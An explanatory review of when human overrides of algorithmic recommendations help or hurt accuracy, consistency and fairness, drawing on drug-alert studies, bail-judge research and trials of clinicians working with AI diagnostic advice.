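# Human override of algorithmic recommendations: when discretion reduces accuracy, consistency or fairness

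## What an override is and when it pays

Many institutions divide a decision between an algorithm and a person. The algorithm, which may be anything from a points score on a form to a large machine-learning model, produces a recommendation, and a judge, clinician, manager or official then decides. There is a *human in the loop* when a person sees the algorithm's output before a decision takes effect. That person has *final authority* if they can make the decision regardless of the recommendation. An *override* is a final decision that differs from the recommendation. Institutions usually defend this arrangement as a safeguard, on the empirical assumption that people will catch the algorithm's mistakes and accept its other recommendations.

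CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011), a case report from the malpractice insurer of Harvard's hospitals, describes an override with all of these parts. A patient who took digoxin, a heart drug, moved to a rehabilitation facility. Her list of home medicines gave the dose as 0.0625 without a unit, nobody checked the entry, and the order reached the pharmacist as 625 micrograms instead of about 62. The pharmacist's computer, doing little more than comparing two numbers, correctly warned that the dose exceeded the daily maximum. The pharmacist overrode the warning without contacting the physician who had written the order, although hospital policy required it. The patient received ten times the intended dose and died.

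One death shows that an override can do harm, but not that the pharmacy would do better without overrides, since the same pharmacist may have dismissed a hundred pointless warnings that month. To find out, researchers compare the results of many cases with the *algorithm-alone baseline*, the result that would follow if decision-makers carried out every recommendation. They also record *adherence*, the share of recommendations that decision-makers follow, and the override rate, which is the remaining share.

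We can judge whether an override improves decisions by at least three measures: accuracy, consistency and fairness. Accuracy is the share of decisions that turn out right. It is often hard to measure because an institution may see the outcome only for people it treated in a certain way. For example, a court learns whether a defendant skips trial only if a judge has released that defendant on bail. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*. Consistency means that similar cases get similar decisions, and *noise* is unwanted variation between those decisions. Fairness concerns how decisions or errors differ between groups. Such a difference is called a *disparity*, and its meaning depends on which cases are compared (all applicants, say, or only applicants with the same score). *Debiasing* means changing an algorithm, or the decisions made with it, to remove a systematic error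 against a group.

Overrides can reduce consistency or fairness without changing accuracy. If a reviewer's overrides correct ten wrong decisions and spoil ten right ones, accuracy stays the same, but twenty people now have a decision that another reviewer might not have made. If the lenient overrides went mostly to one group and the harsh ones to another, they have also created a disparity.

### Why people keep the final say

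The best argument for allowing overrides is *private information*, meaning facts that the person can see and the algorithm cannot. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who tells the doctor that they haven't been taking a prescribed medicine. The chart doesn't record this, so a recommendation computed from the chart is based on the false premise that the patient is taking the medicine.

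Accountability can justify allowing overrides even when they don't raise accuracy. Someone has to explain the decision to the person it affects, hear objections and take the blame for carelessness, and in some places the law requires a human decision-maker. An institution may reasonably give up some accuracy to have an official who answers for the result, but it ought to know how much it is giving up.

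Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that medical models learn from populations, perform reliably on common presentations and fail on unusual ones. For example, image classifiers trained on patients of mixed ages failed on children's wrist X-rays, where growth plates change the picture. Toma and Yusupov conclude that clinical judgement has to bridge the gap between the population statistic and the individual patient. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion also depends on doctors being good at unusual cases, and they have seen few of them too. Somebody must also notice that a case is unusual, and Toma and Yusupov themselves suggest using a second algorithm to flag patients who differ from those in the training data.

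### The broken leg

Psychologists argued about exceptions to statistical formulas long before machine learning. Paul Meehl of the University of Minnesota gave the classic example in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula uses facts such as a professor's age and academic speciality to estimate a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone sensible would disregard the formula after learning that the professor had just broken a leg.

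Meehl's broken-leg example works because the fact is easy to verify, the formula lacks it, and it almost certainly affects the outcome. A doctor's sense that a patient is somehow different has none of those properties, and Meehl did not offer the example as a general licence for intuition. His book compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts mentally, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same facts. In all of the roughly 20 studies that had compared the two by then, the statistical method equalled or beat the expert, even though many of the equations were far from the best possible.

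Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed a much larger literature in 1989 and reached the same conclusion. They added that experts who are free to depart from a formula find too many broken-leg exceptions, and are wrong about more of them than they are right about. Their *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (1993) opens with parole decisions in Pennsylvania. Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) and found that mechanical rules were about 10% more accurate on average. The rules were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, so in more than half they had a small advantage or none. Across this literature, mechanical rules are usually as good as expert judgment and often better.

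Most of these comparisons tested the expert against the rule. An institution that lets people override the rule combines the two, and the combination can be better or worse than either alone.

### The arithmetic

For yes-or-no decisions a short formula covers the mixture. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the algorithm is right, *o* the share of cases in which the person overrides it, and *q* the share of those overrides that are right. With only two options, an override is right exactly when the recommendation was wrong. Right overrides therefore add *oq* to the algorithm's accuracy. Wrong overrides subtract *o*(1 − *q*), because each one spoils a decision that the algorithm had right. So:

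final accuracy = *a* + *oq* − *o*(1 − *q*) = *a* + *o*(2*q* − 1)

Overriding raises accuracy only if *q* is above one half. Suppose that, of 1,000 cases, the algorithm is right in 85% and the person overrides it in 20%, or 200 cases.

| Share of overrides that are right (*q*) | Errors repaired | Right decisions spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (overriding at random) | 30 | 170 | 71% |
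| 40% | 80 | 120 | 81% |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 85% |
| 75% (the most possible) | 150 | 50 | 95% |

A reviewer who overrides at random catches an error 15% of the time, which is the algorithm's error rate. The reviewer at 40% finds errors at more than two and a half times that rate but still lowers accuracy by four percentage points. The last row also shows that anyone who overrides 200 times must reverse at least 50 correct decisions, because the algorithm makes only 150 errors.

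The test also gets harder as algorithms improve. To break even, a reviewer must find errors at 3.3 times the chance rate when the algorithm is right 85% of the time, and at ten times the chance rate when it is right 95% of the time.

Researchers use the term *complementarity* when a person and an algorithm together do better than either does alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) illustrates this with a screening tool for dengue fever. Ideally, diagnoses made with the tool would be more accurate than the user's judgement or the tool's advice alone. Complementarity is harder to achieve when there are more than two options, because a person who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw an AI model's two candidate answers to low-confidence questions. When they rejected an incorrect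 suggestion, they were right only 28.9% of the time.

So far every error has counted the same, which is seldom reasonable in medicine. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. This doctor orders a biopsy once the risk passes 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and so implicitly treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

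The same ratio moves the break-even point for overrides. If the algorithm recommends no biopsy and the doctor orders one anyway, a right override prevents nine units of harm and a wrong one adds one unit. Such overrides reduce total harm when 9*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, which means more than 10% of them must be right. If the doctor instead cancels a biopsy that the algorithm recommended, a right override prevents one unit of harm and a wrong one adds nine, so more than 90% must be right.

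Of the 200 overrides in the earlier example, 40% were right. If all 200 were towards treatment, the 80 repaired misses add 720 units and the 120 false alarms subtract 120, a net gain of 600 even though accuracy fell. If all 200 were away from treatment, the net result is a loss of 1,000. Someone who chooses the ratio afterwards can therefore make almost any record of overrides look good. Fixing a plausible range beforehand guards against this. For prostate biopsy, Vickers and colleagues consider it unreasonable to demand a risk above 20% before acting. Below that, they let the threshold vary with whether the patient fears the cancer or the procedure more.

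### What an override rate leaves out

Institutions can record *o* easily but *q* only with difficulty, so the override rate is often the only figure available. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that the same override rate can lead to very different accuracy. If an algorithm is right in 66.7% of cases and people follow it in 66.7% of cases, final accuracy can range from 33.3%, when every override replaces a right decision with a wrong one, to 100%, when every override corrects an error.

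A high override rate may come from *algorithm aversion*, giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, and a low one from *automation bias*, accepting the advice when available evidence shows it is wrong. Either rate may equally come from good judgement. To tell these causes apart, researchers look at correct and incorrect advice separately, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives the usual terms, over-reliance for accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance for rejecting correct advice. Participants in the *Human-AI Complementarity* experiment could tell good advice from bad, but only slightly, adopting the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was correct and 61% of the time when it was not.

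Some experiments ask people for a decision before showing them the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* uses this method to measure how often people who were initially right keep their decision despite wrong advice, and how often people who were initially wrong switch to follow correct advice. When the advice matches the first decision, the method can't show whether the advice had any influence.

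Outside the laboratory, the word "override" can mislead, because people sometimes override one computer output in deference to another. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) describes a 16-year-old at a San Francisco hospital who took 38.5 doses of an antibiotic instead of one in 2013, after somebody typed one wrong number into the electronic record. It reports that safety checks flagged the dose at each stage, but staff kept it each time because everyone trusted the record.

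Overrides of drug alerts of this kind are the best studied. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that prescribers overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. These rates seem to reflect the volume of alerts rather than mass algorithm aversion. In two Saudi hospitals, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered for inpatients. Staff overrode 95% of all alerts, and for 37.7% the records contained no reason.

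Many alerts are also irrelevant. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers checked the records behind 382 alerts and found 28 of them (7.3%) clinically relevant. The sample came from 20 medicines whose alerts doctors often override, so the share is probably higher among alerts in general. A doctor who overrode all 382 would have been right 354 times. Whether that is better than heeding them all again depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If missing a relevant alert is nine times as bad as heeding an irrelevant one, overriding every alert does less total harm than heeding every alert (252 against 354). At twenty times as bad, it does more (560 against 354).

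Results are more mixed when alerts are better filtered. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), Slight, Seger and colleagues studied drug-interaction warnings in primary care practices that had already screened out unimportant ones. Prescribers accepted 40% of the warnings. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the doctors who overrode most and judged 68.2% appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure and heart damage.

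Across the studies in the 2020 review, reviewers judged between 63.4% and 100% of allergy alert overrides appropriate, and between 0% and 95% of drug interaction alert overrides. Such wide variation must partly reflect differences in the alerts and in the reviewers' criteria. "Appropriate" is also a looser standard than "right", because reviewers accepted reasons such as "will monitor", and Poly and colleagues found no confirmation that the monitoring took place.

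However, overrides judged inappropriate were linked to more harm in one intensive-care study in the review, with 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate overrides. Harm can still be rare. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes a review of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care that identified seven adverse drug events. Both studies compare one kind of override with another, so neither includes the algorithm-alone baseline, which is what happens to patients when doctors obey every alert, including those that would deny patients a drug they need.

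Singh and colleagues think that overrides are evidence from which a system can learn, and that the usual reading of these rates, as a failure to minimise, is "exactly wrong". They sort overrides by cause. A doctor may know something the chart omits, disagree on the same facts, lack the time, be following a clinic protocol, or lack the skill to carry out the recommendation. The classification comes from work in a live deployment, and they have not yet reported tests of its predictions. They acknowledge that doctors do not label their overrides, so the cause has to be inferred. The cause matters when override rates are used to correct an algorithm. Suppose that 35 of 50 primary-care doctors decline to start a recommended heart-failure drug because they have never prescribed it and do not trust themselves to. A system that treated those refusals as evidence against the drug would stop recommending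 a treatment that works.

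## Bail judges who overrule a risk score

Studies of drug alerts don't show how well the algorithm would do alone, but economists have estimated this for bail. A bail judge decides whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. In many American courts, the judge first sees a recommendation and a risk score computed from facts such as age and past convictions. Bail suits this research because the outcome is fairly easy to define. Researchers usually count *pretrial misconduct*, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends.

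Selective labels make it hard to tell whether judges' overrides reduce accuracy. The court eventually learns whether a judge was wrong to release someone the algorithm recommended detaining, but never whether a judge was wrong to detain someone it recommended releasing. Testing the algorithm only on released defendants will make it seem better than it is if judges have any skill, because the defendants with low risk scores in that group also looked safe to a judge.

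In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict misconduct and compared simulated releases based on its predictions with the releases judges had actually made. To deal with the missing outcomes of detained defendants, they used the fact that some judges release many more people than others. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, cite this work as showing that an algorithm can substantially outperform a bail judge working alone. They then ask whether a judge who sees a score and may overrule it does better than the score alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note in *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the field, that the two questions can have different answers.

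### The court and its score

Angelova and colleagues studied a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to adopt a pretrial risk score. Their data cover 37,855 cases before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Facts such as age at first arrest, earlier felony convictions and being on parole add points to the score, and the total falls into one of six bands. One score covers missed court dates and another covers new arrests. Defendants in the top band for new arrests, about 16% of cases, get a recommendation of detention.

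The judge receives a report with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. The report also includes information the formula doesn't use, such as the defendant's race and sex, a description of the charges, an address and any warning from a pretrial officer. Judges in this city generally decide from the report before the hearing, which is held by video and usually lasts less than five minutes. Most of the information that judges have and the formula doesn't use is therefore in the report, which researchers can also read.

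The recommendations had some influence on judges, whose release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention. Judges still overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% of all recommendations.

### Separating skill from leniency

A judge can have two quite different reasons for overriding. She may agree with the algorithm about who is riskier than whom but think that the city should release more people, or fewer. Or she may disagree about who is risky. Only the second kind of disagreement tests her predictions. Angelova and colleagues isolate it by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

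effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate when it releases the same share of defendants

Both rates include misconduct only among released defendants. A positive result means the judge's choices led to more misconduct than following the score's ranking would have.

Suppose Judge A hears 1,000 cases and releases 800 people, of whom 128 (16%) commit misconduct. To match her release rate, the algorithm would release the 800 people with the lowest risk scores. Comparing her decisions with the algorithm's gives four groups.

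| Group | Defendants | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 700 | 91 |
| Judge A releases, algorithm detains | 100 | 37 |
| Judge A detains, algorithm releases | 100 | unknown |
| Both detain | 100 | unknown, but irrelevant to either rate |

The algorithm's misconduct count is 91 plus the unknown number in the third row. Its misconduct rate is therefore between 11.4%, if none of those 100 people would have committed misconduct, and 23.9%, if all of them would have. Judge A did better than the algorithm only if the unknown number is above 37, and we can't tell from her own records whether it is. The real data are missing the same kind of outcomes. When Angelova and colleagues filled them in with the best and worst possible cases, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

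Other judges' decisions can be used to estimate what the misconduct rate would be if every low-scoring defendant were released, as the algorithm would do. The court rotates judges through shifts, so judges working at similar times see a similar mix of defendants. Suppose one judge releases 85% of the low-scoring defendants, and 13.2% of those released commit misconduct. For a second judge the figures are 90% and 13.3%, and for a third 95% and 13.4%. Extending a line through these points to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 13.5%.

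For Judge A's 800 low-scoring defendants, 13.5% is 108 people. Subtracting the 91 already known leaves 17 in the third row. She detained 100 people, 17 of whom would have committed misconduct, and released 100 others, 37 of whom did. Her misconduct rate is 2.5 points higher than the algorithm's. Of her 200 overrides, 80 (40%) were right, made up of 63 releases and 17 detentions. By the formula in the previous section, the overrides reduced accuracy by four points.

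Judge B follows the score's ranking exactly but releases 900 people. The additional 100 have higher scores and 35 of them commit misconduct, so her rate is 143 out of 900, or 15.9%. The algorithm would have the same rate if it released 900 people, so her difference is zero. Her raw rate is about as high as Judge A's because she is more lenient than the algorithm, not because she is worse at predicting.

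Angelova and colleagues repeated the extrapolation for a range of score cut-offs and joined the results into a curve. The curve gave them the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate. The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to rely on, so the researchers applied a statistical correction and reported the share of judges above and below the curve.

### What the overrides did

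The judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues calculate that releasing the same number of people in order of risk score, lowest first, would prevent about 300 offences a year in this city.

Comparing the judges with the algorithm alone, without matching release rates, gives a similar result. If the court had followed every recommendation, it would have released about 84% of defendants, with an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8%. The judges released 83%, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. The algorithm was not especially sophisticated, and the share of judges who did worse rises to 95% when the comparison is with a machine-learning model of the kind Kleinberg and colleagues used.

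The most quoted finding is that nearly 70% of judges did no better than random, meaning that releasing the same number of defendants by lottery would have led to less misconduct. This result is much less certain. A lottery would give the average misconduct rate of all defendants, which Angelova and colleagues estimate at 14.7%. Since the rate among people actually released was 15.9%, the 17% of defendants who were detained would need to have a rate of about 9% if released. It is hard to believe that judges who could see the risk scores detained the safer defendants. The 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, which becomes about six points in the figure for the detained group, so the data are also compatible with the detained defendants being riskier.

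The share of judges who do worse than random varies widely across the checks in the appendix. It is 20% if misconduct means only missed court dates, 41% without an adjustment for the time of the shift, and 92% with a more flexible curve in place of the straight line. The share who do worse than the algorithm is at least 74% in every check. The checks support the conclusion that most of these judges would have done better by following the score, but not that most would have done better by deciding at random.

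The *Review of Economic Studies* published the study online in 2025. In that version's abstract, Angelova and colleagues repeat that 90% of judges underperform the algorithm, 10% outperform it and most make overrides "no better than random". The estimates of 2.4 points, 15% and nearly 70% come from the 2023 working paper.

### What the better judges did differently

Luck alone does not explain the differences between judges. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and found that judges who performed better in the first half tended to perform better in the second. The correlation was 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise.

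To study the judges' behaviour, the researchers divided them into two groups. The better group included every judge with less than a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm, so a judge could qualify without beating it. This group handled about a fifth of all cases, and its misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's. The weaker group's rate was 3.5 points above the algorithm's.

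The better and weaker judges used the facts in the formula in very similar ways. They overrode the algorithm about equally often, at the same scores and for similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues modelled each group's decisions using only these facts, then estimated how each group would have done had it always followed its usual pattern. Both would have done slightly worse than the algorithm, by nearly the same amount. The better judges actually did better than their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups must therefore come mainly from information that the formula lacks.

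Some of that information is in the report. Among defendants with the same score and similar records, an out-of-state address lowered the chance of release by 9 percentage points before the weaker judges and by 3 points before the better ones, although it barely predicted misconduct. The weaker judges also gave too little weight to some facts that did predict it, such as a violent charge involving an adult victim. But these habits explain only a small part of the gap, since a model of the weaker judges' decisions that includes the additional facts from the report accounts for about 1.0 of their 3.5 points. The researchers found no pattern in the rest, which is consistent with much of it being noise.

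Some of the noise came from judges reacting to earlier cases. After judges heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime, such as homicide or rape, while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts before returning to normal. Two people with the same record could therefore get different decisions because of an earlier case that had almost no bearing on either of them. The rate fell by 5.6 points in the weaker group of judges and hardly changed in the better group, though the difference between the groups narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Most of the additional detentions were of people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and misconduct among those released did not detectably decline.

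The groups also set different conditions. The weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to demand money bail, which the defendant must pay to get out. The better judges were 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to order supervision. Angelova and colleagues suggest that judges who set money bail without knowing what a defendant can afford release some risky people and detain some safe ones. If treatment and supervision themselves prevent misconduct, part of the better judges' advantage may also come from these conditions rather than from predicting who was dangerous.

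Twenty-eight judges also answered a survey about what mattered to them in setting money bail. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic facts, above all race, while the better judges put more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. This fits the court records, but the sample is small and judges may not describe their own reasoning accurately. Experience, political party and having a law degree did not predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

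### Whether the judges wanted something else

These results all depend on the extrapolation being roughly right. A straight line could mislead if, for example, the most lenient judges were unusually good or bad at spotting risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore tried a version that extends the line only as far as the most lenient real judge at each cut-off and assumes the worst or best about everyone beyond that point. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The check works because some judges release nearly everyone with a low score, which leaves few low-score defendants to make assumptions about.

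It is harder to test the method's assumption that, once the release rate is fixed, judges care only about misconduct. The law in this city sets the same standard, and judges there receive explicit instructions not to pursue other goals. But a judge might release a single mother with a fairly high score because her children would otherwise go into care, and detain a lower-risk man with no dependants. The method would then rate the judge as a poor predictor, even if the judge had assessed both risks perfectly.

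Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges did worse than the algorithm because they had other goals. To allow for judges caring more about violence than about missed hearings, the researchers repeated the analysis for violent arrests alone and then with each offence weighted by its cost to society. More than 90% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. More accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps, which suggests that judges were not trading accuracy for racial fairness. To allow for judges favouring certain kinds of defendant, the researchers compared only defendants of similar age, education, race or seriousness of charge, and at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm within every group.

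These checks rule out the simplest alternatives, but not mercy that depends on the details of a case, such as the mother's children, because those details vary among people of the same age, race and charge. Angelova and colleagues accept that if such mercy explains their result, the judges fell short of their legal mandate but did not necessarily mispredict anything.

There is direct evidence that bail judges respond to other pressures. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. A judge who merely becomes stricter before an election does not invalidate the method, because the comparison adjusts to the release rate. But the finding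 makes it harder to believe that judges consider only misconduct.

### A trial that hid the score from the judge

Every judge in the mid-Atlantic city saw the score, so the study can't show whether seeing it helped them. Researchers tested that in an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely known risk score. The PSA uses nine facts, including age and past convictions, to rate the risks of a missed court date, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation of either cash bail or a *signature bond*, a written promise to return to court.

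In the experiment described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and the judge received the PSA only if the number's last digit was even. With or without the PSA, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes also heard from the defence about the person's job and family. The first results cover 1,891 people.

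Researchers cannot count needless cash bail directly, because they don't know how someone who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment gets around this selective-labels problem by making the two groups alike, so the same share of each would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If more of these people got a signature bond in one group, correspondingly fewer got needless cash bail.

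In Imai and colleagues' counts for new arrests, the share of all defendants who got a signature bond and had no new arrest was 52.4% without the PSA and 53.1% with it, so needless cash bail fell by 0.7 points. The share who got a signature bond and had a new arrest fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Altogether, wrong decisions fell by less than two points. With groups of this size, the margin of error on such a simple comparison is about seven points either way, so the PSA may have had no effect, or it may have reduced or increased wrong decisions by several points.

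Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed slightly updated data with more refined methods and also found no significant change, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new arrest or a violent one. The judge's decisions differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24% when the judge had, but this greater agreement did not detectably improve accuracy. One limitation is that the same judge handled both odd and even cases and could have applied something learned from the PSA in one case to the next, which would make the two groups more alike and hide part of any effect.

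The trial had no group in which the court always followed the PSA's recommendations, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still estimate a range for the result. In 357 cases the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, so the outcome is known. In 159 cases the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge imposed cash bail, so they calculated the best and worst possibilities. Even under the possibility most favourable to the PSA, following its recommendations would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge imposed. Ben-Michael and colleagues kept the conclusion that replacing the judge with the algorithm would make decisions worse when they published the paper in 2025.

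### Why the two studies disagree about the algorithm

This appears to contradict the finding from the mid-Atlantic city, where following the algorithm would have improved decisions. Much of the conflict may arise because the PSA was stricter than the judge. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in only 25%, and Ben-Michael and colleagues compared these decisions without matching the rates. Following a formula that recommends cash bail far more often than the judge imposes it will lead to more needless bail, even if the formula ranks defendants just as well. The comparison is the right one for a county deciding whether to replace judges' decisions with the PSA's recommendations at its existing cut-offs. It doesn't show that the judge was better at telling risky defendants from safe ones, which is what Angelova and colleagues measured.

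The result in Wisconsin also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, the judge working without the PSA is clearly preferable to the PSA alone if one needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed date. For violent arrests, a needless cash bail only has to be 0.35 times as bad as one arrest. Below those ratios neither is clearly better, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no ratio between 0.01 and 100 at which the PSA alone was clearly better.

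Differences in what the judges knew may also matter, because an override is more likely to be right when the judge has information the algorithm lacks. The judge in Wisconsin had a police officer's account of each arrest and could hear from both lawyers, whereas judges in the mid-Atlantic city mostly decided from a form. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 too imposed more needless cash bail than the judge. Today's models are far more capable, but they would face the same limit if given only a defendant's age and criminal record.

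The trial can't show whether some judges used the PSA well and others badly, because its results are averages. With 62 judges, Angelova and colleagues could distinguish good overrides from bad ones judge by judge, but they had to rely on assumptions that random assignment would have made unnecessary. The average loss in their study was 2.4 points, yet a minority of judges improved on the algorithm. The average effect near zero in Wisconsin could also be a mix of good and bad overrides. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the wider literature and found that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. They found little evidence about when judges' frequent overrides make those decisions better or worse.

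## Why doctors lose accuracy that the AI offered

The effect of giving a human the final say is easier to test directly in medicine than in bail. The correct answer for a stored X-ray or a written case doesn't depend on what the doctor decides, whereas a court never learns how a detained defendant would have behaved. Researchers can give the same case to a doctor, a doctor with AI advice and the AI alone, and score all three. In these studies, AI advice usually makes doctors more accurate, but they still tend to be less accurate than the AI alone.

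### Doctors, assisted doctors and the AI alone

In the first trial to draw wide attention to this pattern, Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians written cases to diagnose and let a random half of them use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The physicians with GPT-4 did not score significantly higher than the others, who used ordinary reference works and had a median score of 74%. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%. In a second trial, on treatment decisions, GPT-4 raised physicians' scores, but Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Consilium* that the assisted physicians took longer and did no better than GPT-4 alone.

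Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, a person and an algorithm together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The loss came mainly from tasks where the algorithm outperformed the person. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, caution that most of these experiments predate today's language models and that many used simple classifiers. Results also varied across experiments far more than chance would explain, so the average does not reliably predict the result in any one setting.

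Newer studies use stronger models and harder cases. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) built a test from real medical questions and used it in a randomised trial in April 2026. Primary-care doctors had sent these questions about their patients to specialists at Stanford, who answered from the medical record without an examination. For each of 100 cases, three doctors rated about 40 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, on a scale from harmful to necessary. A plan scores well if it includes the necessary actions and avoids the harmful ones, and a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one.

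In the trial, 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases. They had ordinary references for two cases, a chat window with GPT-5.4 for two, and any tool they liked for two. They wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but even when they used it, their plans scored below those that leading models produced alone for the same 100 cases.

Wu and colleagues then calculated how the physicians would have scored if they had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them to their own plans. The combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's answers, so the physicians had thought of useful actions that the AI missed.

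*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused Goh's cases and scoring with 70 clinicians, but replaced the plain chat window with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case, and the program then listed their points of agreement and disagreement and criticised each diagnosis. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its analysis first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% for clinicians using ordinary references. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the assisted scores. But the AI-alone average comes from only 30 answers, so the trial could easily have missed a real gap of a few points.

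Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed 8,723 reads from a chest X-ray study and a melanoma study, which they divided into six settings. Each read is one clinician's judgement of one case. Clinicians and the AI both estimated the probability of disease, and each estimate lost points equal to the square of its error. For a healthy patient, an estimate of 30% loses 0.09 points and one of 20% loses 0.04.

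| Setting | Reads | Assisted doctor's gain over doctor alone | Assisted doctor's shortfall against AI alone | Share of the doctor–AI gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no patient history | 1,980 | 0.0056 | 0.0175 | 24% |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | 1,977 | 0.0024 | 0.0143 | 14% |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no history | 875 | 0.0185 | 0.0246 | 43% |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | 875 | 0.0106 | 0.0157 | 40% |
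| Melanoma, AI advice | 1,508 | 0.0836 | 0.0206 | 80% |
| Melanoma, AI advice with explanations | 1,508 | 0.0713 | 0.0328 | 68% |

The last column divides the doctors' gain by the gain they would have made by adopting the AI's estimate every time. In all six settings, assisted doctors were more accurate than unassisted ones but less accurate than the AI. Two of the gains, both for X-rays with a patient history, are small enough to be due to chance. The shortfalls relative to the AI are all at least 1.9 times their standard errors, so they are less likely to be due to chance.

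The loss can be much larger when the advice is surprising. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built *RareLens*, a system that combines several language models to recognise and manage rare diseases, and tested it with 23 physicians on 1,287 past cases, 371 of which were rare diseases. A rare case counted as a success only if every step was right, from the first suspicion to the prognosis. RareLens alone succeeded in 21.3% of the rare cases, physicians with RareLens in 10.0% and physicians without it in 0.8%.

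This measure doesn't count false alarms. At the first step, flagging patients who might have a rare disease, RareLens caught 78% of the rare cases, assisted physicians 57% and unassisted physicians 37%. But overall accuracy at that step was similar for all three, so RareLens must have flagged more patients with ordinary illnesses than the unassisted physicians did. Whether it was the better screener depends on how bad a missed disease is compared with an unnecessary work-up, as in the earlier biopsy example.

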